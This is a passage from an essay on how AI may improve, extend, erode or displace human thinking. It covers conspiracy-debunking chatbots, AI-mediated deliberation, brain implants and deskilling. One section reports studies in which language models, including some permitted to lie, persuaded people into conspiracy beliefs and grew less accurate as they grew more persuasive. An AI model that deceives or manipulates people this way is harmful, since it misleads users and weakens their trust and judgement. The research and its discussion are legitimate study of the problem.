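The best-known experimental support for the collective view concerns conspiracy beliefs, which many psychologists thought evidence could hardly change. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo that averaged about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model argued against the theory by answering each person's evidence, while in the control group it discussed an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

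In the first study, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second, 12.3 points more. Belief had not significantly rebounded when the researchers recontacted participants from the first study two months later. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. Still, only 27.4% of the treated participants in the first study ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still believed the theory, but with less confidence.

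In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and that an error in the code for merging data had put extra rows into the public dataset. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers found the inconsistencies themselves. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. The average reduction was still about 20% of the initial belief, so the main finding holds. The more detailed figures above come from the original article and may change slightly.

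Later experiments tested why the conversations work. *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, varied the dialogue in eight ways and found that the effect persisted under most of them. ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, attributes the effect mainly to the facts in the model's answers. Who participants think they are talking to seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought the AI was human. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) takes this as a sign that the quality of the arguments explains the effect.

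The method has also worked on a politically charged belief. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. AI conversations lowered their confidence in those claims more than simply stating that the claims were wrong did, and confidence fell most among the strongest believers. Appealing to participants' values worked no better than giving them information. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test of the method on new rumours, with 789 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter conspiracy theories before they become entrenched.

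Members of the original team also worked on several of the follow-ups, so replications by unconnected groups would add more than another study involving that team. People can also come to hold truer beliefs without reasoning better. It is encouraging that participants responded to evidence, but the AI chose and organised that evidence for them. In the first study, belief in other conspiracy theories fell by only about 3 points, which suggests that most participants did not learn a much better way to judge other theories.

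### Drafting what a group can agree on

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI as a mediator. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote down an opinion on political questions. The system, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

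The study involved 5,734 participants. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the AI's as clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together. Successful statements reflected the majority view but also gave weight to minority criticisms. An online citizens' assembly with a representative British sample produced similar results.

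A preference of 56% is modest, since 50% would mean no preference, and the human mediators were not professionals. The system's advantage may be scale, because software can process a thousand opinions as thoroughly as five. But the system does not check facts, so a group can agree on a mistake, and a statement designed for wide approval may leave out the unusual idea that the group most needs. The experiment tested whether people liked and endorsed a statement, not whether such statements lead to better decisions. Testing that would require a study in which groups act on what they agree and researchers record the results.

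### The same methods can mislead

An AI that can talk people out of a falsehood may also be able to talk them into one. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

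For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues ran experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

The 2026 study *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, tests the objection directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers had told the models that they could lie. Belief rose substantially when the model argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it, and truth had no consistent advantage. Participants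 rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative, and they trusted AI more afterward.

The same study also has some encouraging results for the collective view. A later correction reversed the false beliefs, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Conversations that debunked a theory also considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while conversations that promoted one had little effect on the posts.

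These findings suggest that AI conversations can improve public beliefs if the models are required to be accurate. But people who want to mislead can choose models and instructions that remove this requirement. Forethought proposes publicly testing chatbots as well as politicians. In a "flip test", for example, an evaluator gives a model the same scenario twice, changing only which company or party holds a position, and checks whether the model's judgement changes. Similar tests can detect whether a model flatters the user. Publishing the results would help people choose a trustworthy model, but it would not stop a campaign from using an untrustworthy one.

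### Whether reasoning is the bottleneck

Even a well-informed society may be unable to act on what it knows. The town could have an excellent flood forecast and a compromise that everyone accepts, and still wait six years for a permit. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the technology improves. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. If they are right, a group that improves only its reasoning may gain little, because its rules, budgets and habits stay the same.

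Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe, for instance through more testing by computer simulation. Many people who notice the delay instead trust that superintelligence will remove it, or conclude that AI will not matter much.

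That question gives defenders of the collective view a reply. Reforming an institution requires people to predict what a new rule would do, negotiate with those who would lose from it, and check that everyone keeps to the agreement. Some of the proposed tools are meant for this work. Kapoor and colleagues also value existing institutions as a source of stability, so they would probably want such tools to help reform those institutions rather than bypass them.

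But institutions must first adopt these tools. *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, a post on the blog of Ben Goldhaber, who has worked on the Future of Life Foundation's programme, admits that many ambitious projects of this kind have achieved very little and that getting people to use them is plausibly the biggest challenge. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main early users of forecasting tools. It notes that someone inside each organisation will have to stake their reputation on the purchase. Managers whose predictions have often been wrong have little reason to take that risk.

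## The enhancement view: how far human minds could be extended

People who hold the enhancement view think that human minds could go far beyond their present limits, and that this would be good. Tools such as numerals and forecasts leave the brain much as it was, but the enhancement view also covers altering the brain with implants, drugs and genetic changes and, at its most extreme, minds that run on computers.

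### From small gains to very large ones

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general, central capacity far above the most that any living person could reach without new technology. His three candidates are cognition, emotion and the capacity to stay healthy and active. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, and the ability to appreciate music, humour or mathematics.

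Bostrom starts from the value people already place on small mental gains, as when they drink coffee to stay alert, regret a bad night's sleep, or pay for schools. He doubts that people want to be only slightly cleverer, because the desire for more ability does not seem to fade as ability grows. Musically gifted people, for example, tend to work harder at music than people with no ear for it. He imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints but no hope of money or fame, and guesses that the most able would work at least as hard as the rest to improve. An extra $100 means little to a millionaire, but more ability still seems to matter to people who already have plenty. If gains keep their value all the way up the human range, he argues, it would be odd if they lost it exactly where the range ends.

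Bostrom offers this as a plausible argument, not a proof, and calls his evidence anecdotal. He also concedes that people may become good at music because they already love it and so practise more, in which case their enthusiasm doesn't show what musical ability is worth.

The case for extending abilities beyond the human range is weaker than the case for improving them within it. A gifted musician can compare her ability with the lesser ability she once had, but nobody can report back from far above the present maximum. It would be a coincidence if the value of greater ability stopped rising at today's best, but it could still tail off beyond that, or depend on something that does not grow with ability, such as having people to talk to. *Transhumanist Values*, another essay by Bostrom, compares us with chimpanzees, which cannot grasp human philosophies or ambitions. The comparison is a good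 reason to think we may be missing a great deal, but it also implies that we are poor judges of whether we would want what we are missing. The argument therefore supports taking the next step and then reassessing, more than it supports aiming for any particular destination.

It also concerns capacities that belong to the person, so owning a brilliant machine does not make anyone posthuman. Bostrom separately considers a world in which machines do everything better than people in his later book *Deep Utopia*.

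### Four items and ten bits a second

Working memory is what a person can hold in mind and work on at once. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put its capacity at about four items, but one item can contain several pieces of information. The number 149217891914 has twelve digits, but someone who recognizes the dates 1492, 1789 and 1914 in it only has to remember three items. Experts outperform novices partly because they have learned to fit more information into each item.

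People also think slowly, at least as far as anyone can measure from their behaviour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate the rate at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their simplest example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. A word has about five characters, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

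2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

People take in information slowly even when slow fingers can't be holding them back. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds of study. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits a second, with hardly any movement. The eyes and other senses gather about a billion bits a second. The brain reduces nearly all of this parallel activity to a single train of thought, and even chess grandmasters consider their possible moves one at a time.

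Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. The estimates they list range from about 5 bits a second for simple choices to 28–45 for reading and 39 for speech, partly because different methods allow for different amounts of predictability. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle concludes from the same evidence that the limit is under 50 bits a second. He was writing for Paradromics, which makes high-bandwidth implants and would have reason to prefer a higher figure.

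A more serious doubt is that these measurements capture only choices that show up in behavior. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the head, and regards its size as an open empirical question. Jiang gives reasons to expect that it isn't enormous, including that brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain pace.

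A current AI model is much faster. Commercial models ordinarily write about 100 tokens a second, which is about 75 words, since a token is a word or a piece of one. By the same calculation used for the typist, that is 375 bits a second. In half an hour, a model writes about as much as a person can read in an eight-hour day, and its user can run several copies at once.

### What an assistant can get round

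Much useful thinking needs very little bandwidth between person and machine. The voter deciding about the flood wall can ask in a few seconds whether any town downstream of a similar wall has gone to court over it, and the AI can search thousands of documents and answer in a sentence. It can also remember what she read last month, redo the engineer's sums and check whether a quotation is genuine. Zheng and Meister make the same point about robotic limbs. If the robot predicts what its wearer probably wants, a couple of spoken words are enough to get him a sip of beer.

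An assistant cannot hold an argument in mind for her. To understand why the wall would endanger the farmer downstream, she has to think of the narrower channel, the volume of water and the shape of the valley together. If the assistant alone puts them together, she has a conclusion and perhaps good grounds for trusting it, but she doesn't see why it is true. The assistant can make her part easier by drawing the valley, putting the steps in a better order, or explaining one difficult step until she can treat it as a single item. This extends what she can understand by teaching her something.

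### An assistant that never leaves

The most limited way to extend human minds is with an AI that people talk to, which more than a billion people already have. It adds knowledge and labour, but its users still read at human speed and have to notice that they need help before they can ask for it.

People would not need to ask an always-present AI for help. It could listen to a meeting, supply a forgotten name and point out that the budget on the screen contradicts last week's. By the end of 2026, most of the parts exist, including smart glasses and earbuds with built-in assistants, and agents that keep working between conversations. Short battery life and the privacy of bystanders are practical obstacles, but limited attention is a more basic one. People in a noisy room can follow only one conversation at a time, so a voice in the ear competes with the person speaking to them.

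The Chicago and Toronto experiment on the timing of AI help suggests that constant help may not be best for thinking. An assistant that waits until its user has had a thought may extend her thinking further than one that offers help at every opportunity.

### Implants that read speech

Brain-computer interfaces pick up neural activity and turn it into text, sound or movement. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* reports that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes them, expects implants to eventually go beyond restoring lost abilities and start "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically".

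The fullest record of daily use comes from a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that had paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how his system works:

1. Four arrays of 64 electrodes record from the part of the brain that controls the muscles of speech.
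2. As he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting.
3. A language model finds the likeliest words, from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.
4. He reads the sentence on a screen, corrects it if he wishes, and can have it spoken in a copy of his old voice.

He used it at home for more than 3,800 hours, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. In tests with set sentences, accuracy passed 99% when he voiced the words at about 31 a minute. Mouthing them silently was faster, at about 50 words a minute, and tired him less, but accuracy was lower, at 96.5%.

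Neuralink announced a faster result in October 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with about one word in 17 wrong. The company did not say what the test involved. An earlier volunteer reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, a rate that *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* compares with ordinary typing and talking. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* notes that about a quarter of that volunteer's decoded words were wrong.

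Counting five bits per word, as for the typist, puts all these rates on the same scale. This method ignores errors, so it makes the less accurate implants look better than they are.

| Way of producing words | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3 |
| Implant in daily use at home | 56 | 5 |
| Neuralink participant, first week | 75 | 6 |
| Earlier implant, small vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 |
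| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Natural conversation | 160 | 13 |
| AI model at 100 tokens a second | 4,500 | 375 |

These devices restore a large part of life to someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person would be having brain surgery to talk at half speed. Cursor control has come closer to matching the unaided hand. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that able-bodied people use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second, and that one Neuralink participant passed 10 within a week. This is a good result, and about what Zheng and Meister would expect. They predict that Musk would communicate through his electrodes at about 10 bits a second and could just as well use a telephone.

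Better hardware may not change this much. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that its device can transfer more than 200 bits a second, but this measures the channel's capacity, not how much a person has to say through it. Jiang distinguishes between the signals an implant can record, the brain states a computer can recognise in them, and what the person means to express. More electrodes help with recording and recognition, but the person still has to form the next thought and choose to express it. A volunteer who used an implant to compose original text at several times the speed of speech would be strong evidence against Jiang's view.

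Getting information into the brain is even harder. Current speech implants send nothing back to the user. Zheng and Meister point out that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient who had received one was still legally blind. Jiang also doubts that anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because a pattern copied from one pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes.

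### Changing the brain, or copying it

Biological enhancement would improve the brain itself, so it might raise the limits that the other rungs only work around. The methods available now have modest effects. Caffeine and prescription stimulants can help healthy people stay alert, but no drug has given anyone a much larger working memory. Some clinics offer to rank embryos by genetic scores linked to intelligence. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing the top-scoring embryo would gain about 2.5 IQ points over an average one. More accurate scores would raise that figure, but thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect, and the same variants may affect other traits. Embryo selection would also do nothing for adults, and parents would wait some twenty years to see the result.

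Whole brain emulation, the most radical form of enhancement, would mean copying a brain's structure and activity closely enough for a computer to run the copy as a mind. A fast enough computer could run it at many times the speed of a living brain, raising the limit of ten bits per second, and programmers could try to enlarge its working memory beyond four items.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides brain emulation into scanning a brain and getting the scan to function. Both are far from done for humans. The McGovern Institute at MIT notes that hundreds of scientists took six years to map a fly's brain, and that mapping a mouse's may take another 10 to 15. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) finds that nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron, and names the shortage of such data as the main obstacle. Emulating animals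 with under a million neurons may be possible within the decade, according to the report, but a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts it at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and perhaps $1 by 2030, at which price mapping a human brain would cost around $86 billion. Most of the expense is checking the map. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for the mouse of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading, work that AI could take over. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts a human emulation in a few decades. Faster AI research could bring that date forward, but it can't supply recordings that nobody has made.

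Emulating a person's brain might also fail to extend that person's mind. Current mapping methods cut a dead brain into thin slices. If a later method spared the original person, her own mind would be unchanged, though she could talk to a faster copy of it.

### Losing what one cares about

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that what is good for people depends partly on their being human. If their abilities went far beyond the human range, they would lose touch with the experiences, projects and relationships they now value. Becoming posthuman might therefore be bad for a human being even if posthumans had excellent lives.

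Bostrom had already answered a version of this in 2008. He points out that children change enormously as they grow up, and that nobody thinks they should stay children. He expects identity to survive best if the changes are gradual and freely chosen, and if people keep their memories, their friends and the use of their old abilities. A promise to a spouse never to become posthuman would be a reason to refuse, but most people have made no such promise.

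The comparison with childhood works less well for someone who already has a settled life. Bostrom describes a posthuman of 170 who listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. A person who loves Mozart can reasonably hesitate to become someone to whom he sounds like bad Muzak. Gradual change doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because a series of steps that each seem harmless can lead to a result she would have refused at the start. Agar's objection is therefore strongest against large, irreversible changes. It has less force against using an AI assistant, because a healthy adult who puts one away for the weekend still has her old tastes and friends.

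In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel worries about the attitude behind enhancement. He thinks people should see their talents partly as gifts, which they did not earn and do not wholly control. He argues that parents who design their children have trouble accepting them as they are, and that successful people who regard their abilities as their own achievement feel less obligation towards people who were less lucky. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) defends enhancement against critics of this general kind. An obvious reply to Sandel is that nature also gives people harmful things, such as dementia. Sandel accepts medicine, so he needs to distinguish healing from improving, which is hard to do for something like the memory loss of normal ageing. His argument is most persuasive about embryo selection, where one person chooses another's abilities. It is a weak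 objection to an adult learning more with an AI, unless access is so unequal that the people who have it stop feeling they owe anything to the rest.

### Who is doing the thinking

Suppose the voter directs ten AI agents, each writing 375 bits a second, while she writes 10. Her share of the output is less than 0.3%. If they produce a brilliant flood plan together, it isn't clear that she has become a better thinker, or that she thought of the plan herself. The extended mind thesis does not settle this, because even if the agents count as part of a larger thinking system, she may be a very small part of it.

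Someone who does only a small share of the work has not necessarily stopped thinking. Zheng and Meister's figures imply that a person's senses take in about 100 million times more information than her behaviour uses, so most of the processing in her own brain already happens without her noticing. A judge can also decide a long case with one word. But the judge has followed the evidence, and the brain's unnoticed processing developed with its owner and serves nobody else. The voter's agents, by contrast, come from a company that may have aims of its own.

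Under Jiang's condition for implants, a decoded word becomes the user's own expression only when the user selects and confirms it. This matters in practice because Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, found that just hearing speech can trigger a speech implant by mistake. In the home study by Card and colleagues, the man judged 53% of his sentences entirely right and corrected another 13%. He left 26% as "mostly correct", so about a quarter of what he communicated contained something he had not quite meant. He could see the difference because he knew what he had been trying to say.

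The voter has no such check if the plan began with the machine. She can approve it without understanding it, but her approval then adds very little thought. To be the plan's author, she has to understand the main reasons for it, and this limits how far a mind can be extended from outside. Even if her agents become a thousand times faster, the part of their work that counts as her own thinking grows only as fast as her understanding of it.

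## The erosion view: thinking that is not practised is lost

Those who hold the erosion view think AI will wear away the skills people need to understand what it tells them. They have two arguments, one for each reason to value good thinking, and writers on AI often conflate them. The instrumental argument is that skills decay without use, and that people need these skills to catch a machine's errors and to learn anything further. The constitutive argument is that people who hand over reasoning, judging and creating to a machine lose part of a good life, even if the machine never makes a mistake.

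### A king's complaint about writing

Plato gave an early version of the instrumental argument in the *Phaedrus* (available in English from the Perseus digital library). Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents letters and promises that they will make people wiser and improve their memories. King Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop practising their memory, and that those who read a great deal without instruction will seem wise while remaining mostly ignorant. Socrates adds that a reader who asks a text what it means only gets the same words again.

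The usual reply to Socrates, that writing was worth some loss of memory, doesn't address his complaint that readers can seem wise without being wise. That complaint applies to Anna, the student who handed in an essay whose argument she had never worked through. A chatbot can answer questions, which Socrates complained that a book can't do. But he wanted learners to have knowledge in their own minds that they could defend, and Anna doesn't acquire that if the chatbot also answers every objection for her. Socrates compares learning to farming, in which a sensible farmer might force a few seeds to bloom in eight days for amusement but sows his real crop in suitable ground and waits eight months.

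### The operator with nothing to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automation can make people less able to step in when it fails. It concerns industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stood by for emergencies. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, including the rare, hard cases, so operators get no practice on the easy ones. When experienced operators change a setting by hand, the process moves smoothly to its new level, whereas beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Operators who have spent years watching a computer may have become beginners again, and they take over only when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual.

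Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for operators to check the computer's decisions when the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than they do.

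She also noticed that the people monitoring the automated plants of her day were former manual operators, with skills that later generations would not have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the concern to AI agents, whose users may never develop the skills they would need to take over. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), junior staff in companies may lose the work that would have taught them judgement, and nobody may notice the loss until a new kind of problem arises. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that we are "killing the path to become an expert" while assuming that experts will be there to operate the systems.

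A better machine can make this loss worse. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that must decide how much to spend on its staff's ability to find errors without an automated checker. A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled staff to catch while it is working, so the organisation spends less on practice. In their illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and the one with the weakest catches 86.8%. When the checker first fails, the first organisation catches 21.5% and the second catches 75.0%.

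These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from a real organisation, and most of the gap closes within ten periods as staff retrain. Managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs money. They also cannot rely on retraining people after a failure. If skill fades by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, existing skill fades three times before the training helps. The organisation must therefore start with about 37% more skill than it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37).

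Some industries require practice for this reason. Gan and Gan describe US rules under which a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, giving them a simulator, although simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. So organisations can preserve skills if someone insists on practice and pays for it, but nobody does this for a person using a chatbot at home.

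### Why easy learning fades

Anna's problem differs from the plant operator's because she is losing the chance to learn a skill she never had. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork study why learning that feels easy often doesn't last. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011), they distinguish how easily someone can recall something now from how firmly it is stored in memory. Performance during practice depends entirely on how easily students can recall the material at that moment, so a student can do well all afternoon and learn very little.

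In one experiment, students learned formulas for the volumes of solids such as a truncated cone. Some practised one type of solid at a time, and others practised the types in mixed order. A week later, the students who had practised in mixed order solved 63% of new problems, and the others solved 20%. Learners often misjudge which method works better. In another experiment, people studied the styles of 12 painters, and most thought they had learned better by seeing each painter's works together, although most had learned better from a mixture.

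Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow learning down but make it last. They include mixing topics, spreading study over time, taking tests instead of rereading, and trying to produce an answer before seeing it. The Bjorks write that people who look up something they could have worked out "rob" themselves of a powerful chance to learn. A chatbot makes it very easy to skip that effort, and its user may well feel that she is learning fast.

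However, a difficulty is desirable only if the learner knows enough to respond to it. A student who can't understand the first line of a proof gains nothing by staring at it for an hour, and an AI that explains the line may let her attempt the rest. The Bjorks' research is therefore a reason to worry about answers given before the learner has tried, but not about help in general.

Sam Gilbert, a cognition researcher at University College London, doubts that AI will cause widespread deskilling. He told Pillay that technology changes people's incentive to use an ability more than the ability itself. Maps, for example, gave people less reason to memorise routes, but people can still memorise them. This is a good reason to expect much of the damage to be reversible. But relearning takes time, which people don't have when they need a skill immediately. It also gets harder if nobody is left to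 teach the skill, or if people no longer realise that they lack it.

### If the machine never failed

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched it to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it. On the constitutive argument, their skill should matter to them even if the computer runs the plant better.

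Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, bases her version of the erosion view on Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues such as honesty and courage by practising them. In *The AI Mirror* (Gordon and Vallor, 2024), an interview about her book of the same name, she gives the example of her email program, which offers to write her replies. If she just presses "Send", she never asks herself whether the message is honest, caring or brave. This is harmless for a marketing email, but she thinks that people who do it all the time lose "the habit of making ourselves who we are".

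Vallor calls the wider danger "moral deskilling". Green defines it in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The idea supports both arguments. Someone who is out of practice may make a cruel decision when no AI is available, which is an instrumental loss. If an AI writes a kinder email than the sender would have written, the recipient is better off, but the sender hasn't been kind in the way that someone who chose the words would have been.

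In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor objects to measuring intelligence by economically valuable work, as OpenAI does when it defines AGI. She would happily give AI her tax forms, but she says that someone who plays with a child as if looking for the most efficient solution is "doing it wrong". She argues, with examples from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, that microwave ovens did not end cooking and treadmills did not end running outdoors because people came to see what the convenient versions lacked.

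*Seeing AI, Seeing Ourselves*, a review in the magazine Comment, fairly complains that Vallor rarely explains how to tell good uses of AI from bad ones. Its other criticism is weaker. Vallor accepts that humans are biological machines, and the reviewer can't see why such a machine should mind passing difficult tasks to another machine. But whether thinking is part of a good life doesn't obviously depend on what the thinker is made of.

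The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, set up a Council on AI Ethics in 2026. Its founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (Boyd, 2026), contrasts two reasons for wanting knowledge. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that people without AI glasses would be at a "cognitive disadvantage" compared with their colleagues and competitors. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, told the founders of a school in 1894 that denying people education denies them the means of freedom and defeats "the very end of their being". Only Douglass's reason would still apply if everyone had the same glasses.

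The council starts from the idea that people are what they repeatedly do. Each time a tired person lets AI write something, the benefit seems larger than the loss, which becomes visible only after thousands of such choices. The poet Meghan O'Rourke, whom Boyd quotes, first found that ChatGPT restored her sense of agency during a chronic illness. Later she felt as if a ghost were controlling her fingers. She fears losing "the felt life of the mind at work" as well as the skill of writing.

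Boyd also gives a counterexample. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student, used ChatGPT to create mathematics problems that her screen reader could read, which helped her succeed in required courses. The AI removed an obstacle, and she did the mathematics herself. The inquiry often begins from ordinary people's unease, but acknowledges that such feelings may be better at raising questions than at proving anything. That caution is sensible, since people have also felt uneasy about technologies that turned out to be harmless.

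The constitutive argument is most convincing when people are thinking about their own lives and beliefs, and much weaker when their mistakes harm someone else. Loving diagnosis is a poor reason for a doctor to keep doing it unaided if an AI would save more patients.

### What the calculator took away

Vallor opens another essay, *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. The standard reply to the erosion view applies this idea to calculators. In *On the Noble Uses of AI*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Kevin Vallier argues that calculators weakened mental arithmetic while mathematicians became better at mathematics than ever. In 1976, for instance, they used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which involved too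 many cases for a human to check. Vallier concludes that some atrophy is acceptable and occasionally beneficial.

Vallier also answers the constitutive argument. John Stuart Mill held that people who have known both bodily and intellectual pleasures would give up the bodily ones first. Vallier expects that people who have moved beyond mechanical work will likewise prefer higher kinds of thinking, which AI can give them time for. This may be true of a mathematician, but Mill's test relies on judges who have experienced both. A student who has always had AI do her reasoning has never solved a hard problem herself, so she cannot compare that experience with the comfort of leaving it to AI.

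Vallier accepts that some losses are dangerous. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. He blames the crash on skills that had weakened from disuse, but notes that automation has made flying far safer overall. He recommends offloading mechanical work while keeping the ability to evaluate, choose and reason through hard cases.

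The difficulty with this rule is that work can be mechanical for an expert but formative for a beginner. To factor *x*² + 7*x* + 12, a pupil looks for two numbers that multiply to 12 and add to 7. If she knows her tables, she quickly finds 3 and 4 and can concentrate on the algebra. Years later she can let her arithmetic get rusty, because it has already helped her learn what came next. The success of mathematicians who learned arithmetic first doesn't show that a child could skip it.

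A better test of whether a skill is safe to lose is to ask which other skills depend on it, and whether a person could spot a wrong answer without it. By this test, extracting square roots by hand is clearly safe to lose. An engineer who has forgotten the method uses a calculator to find the square root of 2,000 and gets 44.72, which looks right because she knows that 45 × 45 is 2,025. If she had typed 200 by mistake, she would have got 14.14, and a rough multiplication would have exposed the error. She still needs to multiply roughly, but hardly anything else she does requires the old method, and she could relearn it from a book.

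The skill of judging whether evidence supports a conclusion fails the test. Suppose an AI tells the voter that a nearby town had eight floods in the decade before it built a wall and four in the decade after, and concludes that walls halve flooding. She ought to ask what happened in similar towns without walls. If floods there also halved, from ten to five, the figures are no evidence that the wall helped. A voter who has lost the habit of looking for a comparison won't notice that one is missing. She can ask the AI to check its reasoning, but she needs the same skill to judge its reply. She also needs it to choose a medicine, read a budget, or decide when to trust an AI.

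These two losses would differ even if the AI were perfectly reliable, because the engineer gives up a procedure she probably never cared about, while the voter stops forming her own opinions.

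## The displacement view: human thinking stops mattering

People who hold the displacement view expect machines to do the thinking that employers, governments and audiences now need from people. Even a voter who stays good at judging evidence, and so avoids the main harm feared in the erosion view, may find that nothing depends on her judgement.

If human thinking stops mattering, institutions that no longer need people may serve them less well. People may also lose the motive to improve their own minds, since doing so may seem pointless if a machine's mind is always better.

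### Losing influence without a takeover

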